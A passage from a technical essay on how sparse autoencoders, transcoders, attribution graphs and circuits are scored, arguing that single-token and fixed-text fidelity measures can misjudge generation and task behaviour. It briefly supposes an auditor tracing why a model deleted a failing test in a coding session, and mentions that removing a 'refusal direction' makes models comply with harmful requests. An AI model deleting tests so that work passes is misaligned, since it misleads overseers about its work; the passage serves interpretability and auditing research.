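
where x̄ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than answering with the average every time.

In some models a single direction dominates this score. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* traces this to a few enormous values at certain tokens. In the middle layers of ten models, these values put 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance along one direction. If w is that direction's share of the variance, and the SAE reconstructs that direction almost exactly, the FVU in all the other directions is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported FVU. For Qwen-2.5-7B the factor was roughly 890. SAEs that explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance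 left 33 per cent of the variance in the other directions unexplained. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back unchanged afterwards reduced the damage to the model's predictions by up to 44 per cent at the same sparsity.

A good reconstruction doesn't show that the SAE has found the right concepts either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) generated artificial activations from a known list of features. Three of the four kinds of SAE they tried explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. On real activations, SAEs with directions or activation patterns partly fixed at random scored almost as well on interpretability as fully trained ones (0.87 against 0.90).

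The damage from an error depends on where in the network it occurs. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models and found that FVU was roughly the same for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, but the residual-stream SAEs raised the model's loss more. Their explanation is that one attention or MLP output is usually a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in it changes little of what later layers receive.

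The direction of an error matters too. Early in 2024, researchers replaced SAE reconstructions in GPT-2 small with random points at the same distance from the true activations and measured the KL divergence again. In the residual stream, the SAE's errors changed the predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random errors did. This looked like a serious defect, as if training had pushed the errors into directions that are important to the model's predictions.

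Later that year, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) gave a milder explanation in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, but the earlier random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, including those that probably have little effect on later layers. Lee and Heimersheim instead generated artificial activations with the same averages and correlations as the real ones, and used the difference between two of them as the direction of each random error. On about 2 million tokens of web text, the effects of the SAE's errors were then much closer to those of random errors. The two were nearly equal in layer 6, but the gap varied between layers, and the researchers could not explain why.

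So SAE errors probably do no more harm than other errors in directions where activations normally vary. They still do more harm than would be expected from their length alone, and they aren't random. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that the model responds to reconstructions mostly as it does to real activations, with a small systematic shift. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) shows that in Gemma 2 9B, larger SAEs do badly on largely the same tokens as a small one. A task with many such tokens could therefore produce a much larger total divergence than would be expected from the average over web text, and switching to a larger SAE may not fix this.

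### Transcoders against pruned neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski found in October 2026 that reconstruction and prediction can rank two interpretations in opposite orders. They asked whether researchers need transcoders, since an MLP already consists of neurons whose contributions add up to its output. As an alternative, they kept only the 50 or so most strongly active neurons at each token and set the rest to zero.

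This pruning alone worked badly in Gemma 3 4B. The KL divergence was high, and the FVU was above 1, which is worse than always answering with the average. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a single matrix that multiplies the pruned output. With this correction, the KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, but the FVU stayed substantially higher than theirs. Adding more trainable terms improved the reconstruction but not the predictions. The corrected neurons also had lower KL divergence than transcoders in other models. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour.

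Some of the neurons' advantage may come from how the researchers trained the linear map. They trained it to reduce KL divergence, which the test measures, as well as reconstruction error, whereas transcoders normally learn only to reconstruct the MLP's output. One family of transcoders did better than the pruned neurons on the replacement score, a measure for attribution graphs.

They also compared how an MLP and its transcoder respond to small changes in their input, by measuring the similarity between their matrices of derivatives. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B the similarity was about 0.3, where 1 would mean the two matrices are proportional. A transcoder can thus give nearly the right output on test inputs and still react differently from the MLP when the input shifts, as happens in free-running generation and in the later layers of a replacement model. Nobody has shown that this mismatch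 makes rollouts diverge, but a fixed-text score gives no reason to rule it out.

A researcher who wants to know what a model will write should therefore choose the interpretation with the lowest KL divergence, even if it reconstructs activations less accurately. Reconstruction error is still useful for comparing interpretations of the same kind. When Gao and colleagues held sparsity fixed and varied only the size of the SAE, KL divergence varied smoothly with reconstruction error.

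Someone who wants a list of concepts might reasonably prefer a transcoder to single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases. For each phrase, they looked at the text that most strongly activated the best-matching unit. The transcoder's unit was active on the phrase itself in 75.6 per cent of cases, while the single neuron almost never was.

### Whose text, and how much of it

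All these scores are averages, and they depend on the text. Lieberum and colleagues used 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens each and recorded the reconstruction error at every position. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the error was close to zero for the first few tokens and then rose rapidly. The error for attention SAEs was almost flat after 100 tokens, while the error for residual-stream SAEs levelled off more gradually. The error for MLP SAEs peaked at about the tenth token and then fell slightly.

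The corresponding figures for the model's loss were too noisy for firm conclusions, though the damage also seemed slightly smaller at the start. A test on passages of 64 or 128 tokens may therefore make an interpretation look a little better than it would on longer ones. Even 1,024 tokens is short compared with an hour of coding work, and a curve that is flat up to that point may not stay flat beyond it.

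Scores also depend on the source of the text. When Lieberum and colleagues divided their test by source, the SAEs did the least damage on formulaic mathematics problems and the most on the proceedings of the European Parliament, which are in many languages. They suspect this is because the SAEs were trained mainly on English.

Because people mostly use chat models, Lieberum and colleagues also tested SAEs on 1,024 rollouts sampled from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B at a temperature of 1. They spliced two kinds of SAE into the chat model, one trained on the chat model itself and the other on the base model, the version before any chat training. The loss on these rollouts rose by almost the same amount with either kind. This suggests that researchers can reuse existing SAEs after further training of a model instead of training new ones.

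Scoring a saved rollout is a fixed-text test, because the unaltered chat model generated every token and the interpreted model only scores them. If the rollout was sampled at temperature 1, the total increase in loss over its tokens estimates KL(P ‖ Q) but not KL(Q ‖ P), where P is the chat model's distribution over rollouts and Q is the interpreted model's.

A smaller experiment tested an SAE on another chat model, Mistral 7B Instruct. Researchers had the model answer about 50 instructions with greedy decoding, then spliced in the SAE at the answer tokens and computed the loss. They had already scored the same SAE on the Pile, a large text collection that includes academic papers, books, code, legal documents and web pages. In both cases they left out a small number of abnormally large activations.

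| Text | Original model's loss | Interpreted model's loss | Loss with activation zeroed | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 1.70 | 1.78 | 10.37 | 99.0% |
| The chat model's own answers | 0.16 | 0.46 | 12.92 | 97.7% |

Loss recovered drops by little more than a percentage point, while the added loss rises from 0.08 to 0.30 nats per token. As a percentage of the original model's loss, the measure used in *Tokenized SAEs*, the added loss rises from 5 to 188 per cent. The geometric mean of the probabilities given to the answer's tokens is 85 per cent for the original model and 63 per cent for the interpreted one. Over an answer of 100 tokens, the added loss comes to 30 nats, which makes the interpreted model about ten trillion times less likely than the original to write that exact answer. This doesn't show that its answers would be worse, because many other wordings might do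 just as well. Nor is 0.30 nats an estimate of KL divergence, because greedy decoding picks the tokens to which the original model gives the highest probability, and an error is likely to lower that probability.

An average score over general text can also miss a behaviour that is rare in that text. Researchers trained two SAEs on a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one using the Pile and the other using conversations with chatbots, with the same settings and 400 million tokens each. They then looked at the model's "refusal direction", the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction makes the model comply with many requests it would otherwise refuse.

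The SAE trained on conversations reproduced the refusal direction much more accurately. One of its dictionary entries approximated the direction about as well as 32 entries from the other SAE. The training text mattered more than the version of the model, since an SAE trained on the base model with conversations did better than one trained on the chat model with text from the Pile. This fits the Gemma result, in which SAEs from the base model worked well on chat. Harmful requests are probably rare in the Pile, so an SAE with a limited dictionary gains little from representing them, and leaving them out barely lowers its score on the same kind of text. The researchers did not check whether the model still refuses the same requests with either SAE inserted, which would have tested task-level fidelity.

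A lower KL divergence on ordinary text can go with worse results on a task. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small. In each pair, one SAE was trained to minimise the usual reconstruction error, and the other was also trained to preserve whatever a simple linear predictor could extract from the activations. On 2,048 passages of web text, the second SAE had the lower KL divergence in every pair, by about 1 to 2.6 per cent.

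Deshpande then gave the interpreted models 2,048 standard prompts, such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The second SAE was less accurate in every pair, by 0.88 to 2.39 percentage points. The differences are small and come from one layer of an old model. But the task requires only one token after a short prompt, so the ranking reversed before errors could accumulate.

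## Explanations of a single prompt: attribution graphs and circuits

To explain why a model wrote a particular word, researchers trace that prediction back through the network to the prompt, or look for a circuit that produces the right answer to one kind of question. A score averaged over thousands of passages can't provide this explanation. Researchers usually check both kinds of interpretation at a single output token, so an interpretation may match the original model exactly on the prompt under study even if it can't be used to generate the following token.

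### Building an attribution graph

The best-known method comes from *Circuit Tracing*, by a team at the AI company Anthropic. It starts from the team's full replacement model of an 18-layer language model. The largest replacement model had 10 million dictionary entries, or *features*, of which about 88 were active at each token. On short passages from a public text collection, its most probable next token matched the original model's 50 per cent of the time. The team excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

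To study a particular prompt more accurately, the researchers build a *local replacement model*:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one. They also record the factors by which the model rescales its vectors along the way.
2. They replace the MLPs with transcoders and hold the attention patterns and scaling factors at the recorded values.
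3. At every layer and position they add back the error term.

With attention and scaling fixed, one feature affects the input of another in simple proportion to its own activity. The researchers can therefore draw a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from a feature s to a later feature t has the weight

A(s → t) = activity of s × w(s → t)

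where w(s → t) adds up all the direct routes from s to t through the residual stream and the fixed attention. The edges into a feature add up exactly to its total input, before the activation function decides whether it fires.

In one example, the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the attribution graph, features for the words *Digital*, *Analytics* and *Group* feed features that promote the first letter of each word, and these feed features that promote "DAG". The researchers reversed the activity of the features for each word in the original model, which weakened the features for the corresponding letters, as the graph predicted.

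### An exact match that stops at the next token

The error terms make the local replacement model match the original on the prompt it was built for, however poor the transcoders are. If an MLP contributes 5.0 in some direction and the transcoders reconstruct −40, the error term is 45.

The team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, a request for malware scrambled with odd capitals and misspellings, and the model refused. Almost every node in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term. The local replacement model refuses just as the original does, but the team could not trace the refusal back to the words that caused it.

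Suppose a program appends "DAG" to the acronym prompt to generate another token. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so everything recorded for the original prompt still holds. The new position, however, has no recorded attention pattern, scaling factor or error term for any layer. Running the original model on the longer text would supply them, but that run already computes the next token. If a researcher did this at every step, the rollouts would follow the original model's distribution exactly, however bad the transcoders were. The researcher could instead compute attention afresh and leave out the error terms at new positions. The transcoders' reconstructions would then go uncorrected at those positions, and the output would no longer be guaranteed to match the original model's.

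An answer of 1,000 tokens would therefore need 1,000 graphs, each explaining one token given the text that the original model had already written.

Fixing the attention patterns also leaves part of the computation unexplained. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" caused this prediction, but not why the model attended to that word instead of another. A model computes new attention patterns for each token it generates, so an interpretation that copies them from the model leaves out a step it would need to generate text itself.

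### What the replacement score measures

The outputs match by construction, so the team compares graphs by how much of the computation runs through features they can study. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and passes through the graph, rather than starting at an error term.

To compute it, they take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. If A is the matrix of scaled edges, the total strength of all paths between any two nodes is an entry of

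B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Nothing in the graph feeds into an error term, so every path traced back from the output ends at either a prompt token or an error term. Suppose the output gets 70 per cent of its input from one feature and 30 per cent from an error term, and the feature gets 80 per cent of its own input from prompt tokens and 20 per cent from another error term. The replacement score is 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56.

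For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model continues with "telephone", the score was 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 with per-layer ones. Both local replacement models give "telephone" exactly the same probability as the original model, so comparing outputs cannot distinguish them. A second measure, the *completeness score*, gives partial credit for each important node whose direct inputs are mostly features. On this measure, cross-layer transcoders scored 0.80 and per-layer ones 0.78.

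The replacement score is calculated from absolute values, so influence against the output counts as much as influence in its favour. The score also describes a run in which the error terms are present, and it does not account for how removing them would change which later features are active. A score of 0.61 therefore does not mean that the features alone would produce the right token 61 per cent of the time.

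The graph that a person reads covers even less. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the most influential nodes and count the discarded ones as errors. For another acronym, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The default setting cut the graph to 55 nodes and lowered the score to 0.70.

### An agent's memory, checked at one token

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* applies this kind of tracing to mem0, a system that keeps facts about a user from one conversation to the next. In mem0, a language model performs three operations: *Write* extracts facts from a conversation, *Manage* decides whether to add, update, delete or keep a stored fact, and *Read* answers questions from the facts retrieved. The researchers built 200 graphs per operation for each of four Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using a transcoder for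 each MLP. They conclude that the smallest model already has a circuit for Manage, while circuits for Write and Read become detectable only at 4 billion parameters.

The smallest model's transcoders might miss circuits that are really there because they are worse than the larger models' transcoders. To check this, the researchers compared the replacement models with the originals on 50 prompts per operation and model size. Each prompt ends partway through a structured reply, so that the next token is the first word of real content, and they compared the models only at that position. The most probable token agreed in 97.3 to 98.7 per cent of cases, depending on the model, which is two to four mismatches in 150 prompts. The average KL divergence, computed over the 100 top-scoring tokens, was between 0.0004 and 0.0026 nats.

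This is far better than the 50 per cent in *Circuit Tracing*. The tokens may have been easier to predict, or the replacement models may have included error terms. The researchers use error terms in their graphs but don't specify whether they also used them in the fidelity check. If they did, near-perfect agreement was guaranteed and doesn't answer the objection.

If the error terms were absent, the check is good evidence about the first content token on prompts like these. Its usefulness depends on the operation. Manage outputs one of ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE, so its first token practically determines the result. For Write, the prompt ends with the word "User", and the tested token is usually a verb. If the user has mentioned planning a trip to Hawaii, the check may show that both models continue with the same verb, but not that both later write "Hawaii".

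We can make a rough estimate for later tokens by assuming that each behaves like the first. If mismatches are also independent, the two models would write an identical 20-token extracted fact between 58 and 77 per cent of the time under greedy decoding. At the highest KL figure, the divergence over the whole fact would be 0.052 nats, so by Pinsker's inequality the models could differ by up to 16 percentage points in how often they get the fact right. The check did not cover later tokens, so the true numbers could be better or worse.

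In addition to single-token tests, the researchers changed the activity of Write and Read features while the whole memory system was running and measured how many facts it extracted correctly. The table shows those results beside the single-token test for Write, in which they set ten features to zero and measured how much more this affected the first token's probability than zeroing random features did.

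| Model size | Effect on first token's probability | Fact recall, unchanged | Fact recall, features set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.004 | 0.540 | 0.536 |
| 4 billion | 0.697 | 0.838 | 0.794 |
| 8 billion | 0.224 | 0.900 | 0.240 |
| 14 billion | 0.351 | 0.922 | 0.968 |

Zeroing the features had by far the largest effect on the first token in the 4-billion-parameter model, but it hardly changed that model's fact recall. In the 8-billion model, the effect on the first token was only a third as large, but recall fell sharply. The 14-billion model extracted slightly more facts with the features zeroed. Zeroing random features changed recall by less than 1 percentage point at every size, so these differences aren't just noise.

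The two tests used different sets of features. For the full system, the researchers chose enough features to cover 80 per cent of the traced influence on both Write and Read, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Even so, ranking the models by the single-token effect would have misidentified the one that depended most on these features for the task. Increasing the features' activity also gave erratic results. In the 4-billion model, multiplying it by five cut recall to 0.218, while multiplying it by ten raised recall to 0.866.

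These experiments show whether particular features affect the finished work. A test of generation-level or task-level fidelity would instead run the whole memory system on the transcoders' reconstructions, without error terms, and compare the stored facts and final answers with those from the original system.

Measuring effects on a single token can still help explain a failure after it has happened, even if it can't show what an interpreted model would have written. When the 8-billion-parameter model answered a question wrongly, the researchers zeroed the features for Write, Manage and Read in turn, and attributed the failure to the operation whose features most affected the probability of the answer's first token. This method agreed with the assigned cause in 76.2 per cent of 193 failures, compared with 73.1 per cent for a language model that read the system's full record.

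### Scoring a circuit by the gap between two answers

Circuit studies usually cover a set of similar prompts instead of just one, but the score still tends to come from one token. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) asked whether language models handle grammar and arithmetic with separate circuits. They tested five models on ten tasks, with 500 pairs of prompts per task. In one pair for subject–verb agreement, the clean prompt "The keys on the cabinet" calls for *are*, and the corrupted prompt "The key on the cabinet" calls for *is*.

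To find a circuit, they estimate how much each connection in the network contributes to the choice between the two answers, and keep the top 2.5 per cent. To test it, they run the model on the clean prompt but overwrite what passes along all the other connections with values from the corrupted prompt. They then measure the difference between the logits of the two answers, which are the model's scores before softmax turns them into probabilities:

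m = logit(*are*) − logit(*is*)

The circuit's *faithfulness* is the share of the original gap that it restores, averaged over all pairs:

F = average of [m(circuit) − m(corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

F is 1 if the circuit restores the whole difference and 0 if it restores none of it. F can also fall outside this range, and is likely to when the denominator is small. Suppose m is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one, and the circuit gives 3.6. The error is 0.4, and the score is 7.6/8, or 0.95. On another pair, the original model barely distinguishes the prompts, and m is 0.3 and 0.1. If the circuit's result is again 0.4 too low, it gives −0.1 and scores −0.2/0.2, or −1. The two scores average about zero, although the circuit was equally accurate on both pairs. Errors can also cancel, since scores of 0.5 and 1.5 average to a perfect 1.

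Kisako and colleagues warn about this, and some of their own scores illustrate the problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for subject–verb agreement scores 1.60 on its own task. To compare tasks, they also divide each circuit's score on a task by the score of that task's own circuit, and this second denominator may be small. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for finding the first operation in an arithmetic expression scores only 0.24 on that task. The circuit for naming categories, such as *flower* for roses, scores 0.26 on it. After division it scores 1.08, which makes it look better at the task than the circuit found for it. They therefore advise checking the undivided scores before concluding that a circuit works on another task.

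A stable score still wouldn't show that the circuit writes the same word as the model. The logit difference compares only two tokens, and it doesn't change if both logits rise or fall together:

| | *are* | *is* | *was* | Gap between *are* and *is* | Most probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10 | 6 | 7 | 4 | *are* |
| Circuit | 5 | 1 | 7 | 4 | *was* |

In this invented example, the circuit's faithfulness is exactly 1, but it produces a different word under greedy decoding. Conversely, if m is 4 and −4 for the two prompts, a circuit with a faithfulness of only 0.6 gives a difference of 0.8, which still favours *are*.

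In this study, the circuit found in Qwen3-8B for school mathematics problems has a faithfulness of 0.99, but the model answers only 36.8 per cent of the problems correctly. The circuit reproduces the model's preference between two numbers, but for most of these problems the model's most probable token isn't the correct one. KL divergence over the whole vocabulary would be a better test of next-token fidelity here.

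### From the first token to the whole answer

Some of the ten tasks have answers longer than one token, so Kisako and colleagues checked whether the same circuits held up on complete answers. They did this for one model, Qwen3-8B, and four tasks. They kept the circuits that they had found from the first token and replaced the logit difference with a comparison of average log probabilities. If y is the right answer to the clean prompt x, and y′ is the answer to the corrupted one,

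m = (1/|y|) Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − (1/|y′|) Σ ln p(y′ₜ | x, y′₁ … y′ₜ₋₁)

where |y| and |y′| are the numbers of tokens in the answers. They applied circuits from all ten tasks to each of the four.

| Task | Example of an answer | Change with complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in words | twenty-seven | Little change |
| Spelling out an expression | two times twelve plus three | Similar overall, but the circuit for arithmetic in words scored lower |
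| Writing a spelled-out expression in figures | 2 * 12 + 3 | Similar overall, but the circuit for arithmetic in words scored lower |
| Finding the first operation to calculate | 2 * 5 | Most language circuits scored lower |

Scores fell most clearly on the last task. The circuits for subject–verb agreement, gendered pronouns and category names all did noticeably worse when tested on the complete answer than on the first token, where they had reached between 54 and 61 per cent of the score of the task's own circuit. The circuit for parsing sentences was the only language circuit whose score didn't fall, but it had started lowest, at about 32 per cent.

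Kisako and colleagues suggest that a complete answer is a harder test than its first token. For "6 + 2 * 5", the first-token test only measures whether the model prefers *2* to *6*, while the longer test also covers the multiplication sign and the *5*. A circuit from an unrelated task may push the model toward the right first token without carrying the information needed for the rest. The researchers think this strengthens the case that language and arithmetic use separate circuits, because part of the apparent overlap disappears with longer answers.

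The test can't show that circuits found on one token fail on longer outputs. The scores that fell most belong to circuits from other tasks, which nobody had proposed as explanations of this one. The researchers also divided every score by that of the task's own circuit, so that circuit gets exactly 1 on both the first token and the complete answer, however well it performs. On the first token, its undivided score was 0.57 and the subject–verb circuit's was 0.31. If these had dropped to 0.40 and 0.22 on complete answers, the subject–verb circuit's divided score would have stayed at about 0.55, and the divided scores would not have revealed that both circuits had declined.

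The test also uses fixed text, so a circuit that would have started the answer with *6* is still given the correct *2*. The researchers describe the experiment as preliminary and propose using whole sequences both to find circuits and to evaluate them. For now, it is modest evidence that a first-token score can exaggerate how well a circuit works outside its own task. Running the circuits without supplied answers would show how well they generate text.

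### When one token is enough

Much of this criticism does not apply to an explanation meant to cover only one prediction. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says attribution graphs partly reveal the steps a model took to produce a particular output. *Circuit Tracing* likewise calls its graphs only "locally valid" and treats explanations that hold across all inputs as a goal it hasn't reached.

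The right single-token test is an intervention, because the local replacement model is guaranteed to agree with the original. The researchers changed features and checked whether the effects matched the graph. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. They also made the same change in both models and compared the effects. These had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. So the graphs are useful but approximate, even for the prediction they were built to explain.

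The reply is a weaker defense of claims about what a model generally does. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. An explanation of why the model predicts "during" in one sentence may therefore fail for the same word in another.

An auditor could still use attribution graphs on a long coding session. If the original model deleted a failing test, the auditor could find the token at which the model committed to this and trace that prediction. The graph might explain why the model made that choice given what it had already written, but not how often it would reach such a point in other sessions.

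## Interpreted models run on tasks and left to generate

To learn how often a model would delete a failing test in other sessions, an auditor could let an interpreted model work through many of them. The interpreted model would have to run on the interpretation alone, because adding back the error terms at every step reproduces the original model. Researchers have seldom tried this with language models. One obstacle is that interpretations that each do little damage alone can ruin a model's predictions when combined.

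### Several SAEs at once

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted up to 15 SAEs into Llama 3.1 8B and measured its loss on prewritten text. They then adapted the model to work with the SAEs. For each weight matrix W they adapted, they added two much smaller matrices, A and B, so that Wx becomes Wx + ABx. They trained only A and B, to reduce the KL divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities and those of the model with the SAEs inserted.

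| SAEs inserted | Loss before adaptation (nats) | Loss after adaptation (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.55 | 2.45 |
| 5 | 9.88 | 2.94 |
| 7 | 7.83 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 9.89 | 3.36 |
| 15 | 11.00 | 5.78 |

Without adaptation, the model gives the true next token a geometric mean probability of about 7 per cent with one SAE and 0.04 per cent with seven. Chen and colleagues point out that a loss of almost 10 nats is worse than that of a model which ignores the context and predicts every token from its overall frequency. They did not have these models generate text, but readable text seems very unlikely at that loss. Five SAEs did more damage than seven, and each set used different layers, so the position of the SAEs probably matters as well as their number.

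With the SAEs in place, adaptation makes the model's predictions much closer to the original's, so the adapted model is the better stand-in. But adaptation also changes the model that the SAEs are supposed to explain, and some of the improvement comes from retrained weights that the SAEs don't describe. In a token-by-token comparison, adaptation lowered the loss on average but raised it on 37 per cent of tokens.

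### Clean and altered inputs

When several SAEs are in place, all but the first receive activations that earlier ones have already altered. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, tried to separate this effect from the error of each SAE on its own. They used two modes of replacement:

- In the clean-input mode, each SAE receives the activation that the original model computed at its layer.
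- In the sequential mode, each SAE receives whatever reaches its layer after the earlier replacements, as it would if the interpreted model were running by itself.

The clean-input mode is called "teacher-forced", but the term here refers to layers rather than tokens. In the usual, token-level sense, both modes are teacher-forced, because the model reads prewritten text in each. Even the sequential mode therefore measures only how errors build up within one forward pass.

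The clean-input mode can't measure even that for ordinary SAEs, because each SAE overwrites the whole residual stream with a reconstruction of the clean activation. This erases the effects of every earlier replacement, so the predictions depend only on the last SAE.

Poduval and colleagues also proposed a new kind of SAE for use at several layers. Much of what the residual stream holds at one layer has simply come through from earlier ones, so separate SAEs spend much of their dictionaries describing the same information. To avoid this, the researchers first predict the activation at a later layer from the one at an earlier layer,

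h₂ ≈ Ah₁ + c

and train the second SAE only on the remainder, h₂ − (Ah₁ + c). To reconstruct h₂, they add the SAE's output to the prediction.

The test used Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, with SAEs at four layers. The new SAEs explained less of the variance in the activations than ordinary ones (78 to 86 per cent, against 82 to 90) but degraded the predictions less in the clean-input mode. The best result with the new SAEs raised the loss from 2.260 to 2.398 nats. In the sequential mode, which was harder because errors pass from layer to layer, ordinary SAEs did better when each could use only a few dictionary entries per token, reversing the clean-input ranking. The new kind still did better with 160 or 320 entries.

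To measure how the errors combine, Poduval and colleagues define *overinteraction* as the loss added by all the SAEs together, minus the sum of the losses that each adds alone. If two SAEs add 0.3 and 0.4 nats separately and 0.9 nats together, the overinteraction is 0.2. For ordinary SAEs it was strongly negative, so the joint damage was less than the sum. A likely reason is that several SAEs lose the same information, which a model can lose only once. The joint damage can still be large when overinteraction is negative. Because the separate losses don't add up to the joint loss, tests of single SAEs are a poor guide to how a model with many of them will behave.

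### Benchmarks with an SAE inserted

Chen and colleagues also tested Google's Gemma 2 models on standard benchmarks with one SAE inserted. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, in HellaSwag the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people answer with a common misconception. Each cell in the table gives the scores of the original model, the model with the SAE, and the model with the SAE after adaptation, in that order.

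| Benchmark | What the model does | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Scores given answers | 49.3 / 44.2 / 45.8 | 70.0 / 64.2 / 65.7 | 72.1 / 70.9 / 71.3 |
| HellaSwag | Scores given endings | 55.0 / 50.9 / 52.1 | 61.2 / 58.3 / 59.6 | 65.3 / 61.0 / 62.7 |
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | Scores given answers | 24.1 / 23.1 / 23.4 | 30.5 / 27.1 / 28.0 | 33.8 / 30.2 / 31.5 |
| TruthfulQA, BLEU | Writes an answer | 30.4 / 29.9 / 30.6 | 43.8 / 40.9 / 42.4 | 41.1 / 40.9 / 38.9 |
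| TruthfulQA, ROUGE-1 | Writes an answer | 26.9 / 28.2 / 28.5 | 42.7 / 39.0 / 40.6 | 40.9 / 41.0 / 38.3 |
| TruthfulQA, ROUGE-2 | Writes an answer | 25.6 / 24.8 / 26.6 | 38.3 / 33.4 / 36.4 | 36.2 / 37.1 / 35.3 |

MMLU, HellaSwag and MC1 test task-level fidelity without requiring the interpreted model to continue from its own text. Each benchmark supplies the possible answers, and a program checks which one the model assigns the highest probability. The SAE lowered all nine scores on these benchmarks, by between 1.0 and 5.8 percentage points. Adaptation recovered some of the loss in every case, but the 9-billion-parameter model regained only about a quarter of its loss on MMLU.

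BLEU and ROUGE measure how many words and phrases a model's short answer shares with reference answers. The SAE changed these scores by at most 1.3 points in the smallest and largest models, and lowered them by 2.9 to 4.9 points in the middle one. Each score has a standard error of about 1.6 or 1.7 points, so most of these changes could be due to chance. Word overlap with a reference also can't show whether a model writes the same answers with and without the SAE, or whether errors would accumulate over longer answers.

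A change in the total score also doesn't show how many individual answers changed. With the SAE, the largest model's MMLU score fell by 1.2 points. This could be because 1.2 per cent of its answers went from right to wrong and the rest stayed the same, or because 11.2 per cent went from right to wrong and 10 per cent from wrong to right. In the second case, the models with and without the SAE would have similar ability but disagree on about a fifth of the questions, which matters to anyone using one to predict the other.

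### Replacing the encoder with written descriptions

An SAE or transcoder is itself a network, which people understand only through descriptions of its dictionary entries. EleutherAI tested whether those descriptions could replace the encoder. A second language model reads a text and an entry's description, then judges whether the entry is active and how strongly. The SAE's decoder turns these judgements into an activation. If the descriptions were complete, the interpreted model would behave almost as it does with the SAE itself.

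The SAE had about 131,000 entries, of which around 50 were active at any token. The second model correctly recognised about 90 per cent of the inactive entries (its specificity), so a complete pass over the dictionary would wrongly turn on about 13,000. It also identified only around 40 per cent of the active entries, or about 20 of the 50. Only about one in 650 of the entries it turned on would really be active, and the rest would fill the reconstruction with unrelated directions. A specificity of 99.9 per cent would still produce about 131 false entries, compared with the 50 that are really active, and 99.99 per cent would produce about 13.

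Raising the threshold to accept only the model's most confident judgements didn't help. EleutherAI raised it until the expected number of active entries was 50, but most of the time none of the accepted entries was really active.

The second model also judged strength poorly. Even when the researchers showed it only active entries, its estimates correlated with the true values at no more than 0.21. In an easier test, they supplied the true strengths and asked the model only to judge whether each active entry was on. If it missed some of the strongest ones, the KL divergence could still exceed 10 nats for a single prediction.

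EleutherAI estimates how accurate the judgements must be to produce "coherent" text, but it bases these estimates on next-token scores, in one case from 100 passages of 64 tokens. It notes that running benchmarks on the altered model would be a better test and leaves this for future work.

*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) tried the same idea on a much smaller model, Pythia 160M. Replacing one MLP with a transcoder, before using any descriptions, raised the loss to that of an earlier version of the model trained on only 25 per cent of the data. Using an SAE in the residual stream raised it further, to about that of a version trained on 10 per cent. The researchers therefore expected that rewriting every MLP would make the model unusable, so they rewrote only one. They also measured next-token loss and did not have the model generate text.

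### Reasoning over thousands of tokens

The most direct test of long outputs used a partly interpreted model. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied what changes when a language model learns to reason at length before answering. They compared the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of it trained further on a larger reasoning model's worked solutions. The second is the original model in this comparison.

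A normal transcoder would have to reproduce everything an MLP does. Hu and colleagues instead kept the base model's MLPs and trained transcoders to add what the further training had changed:

MLP of the base model(h) + transcoder(h) ≈ MLP of the reasoning model(h)

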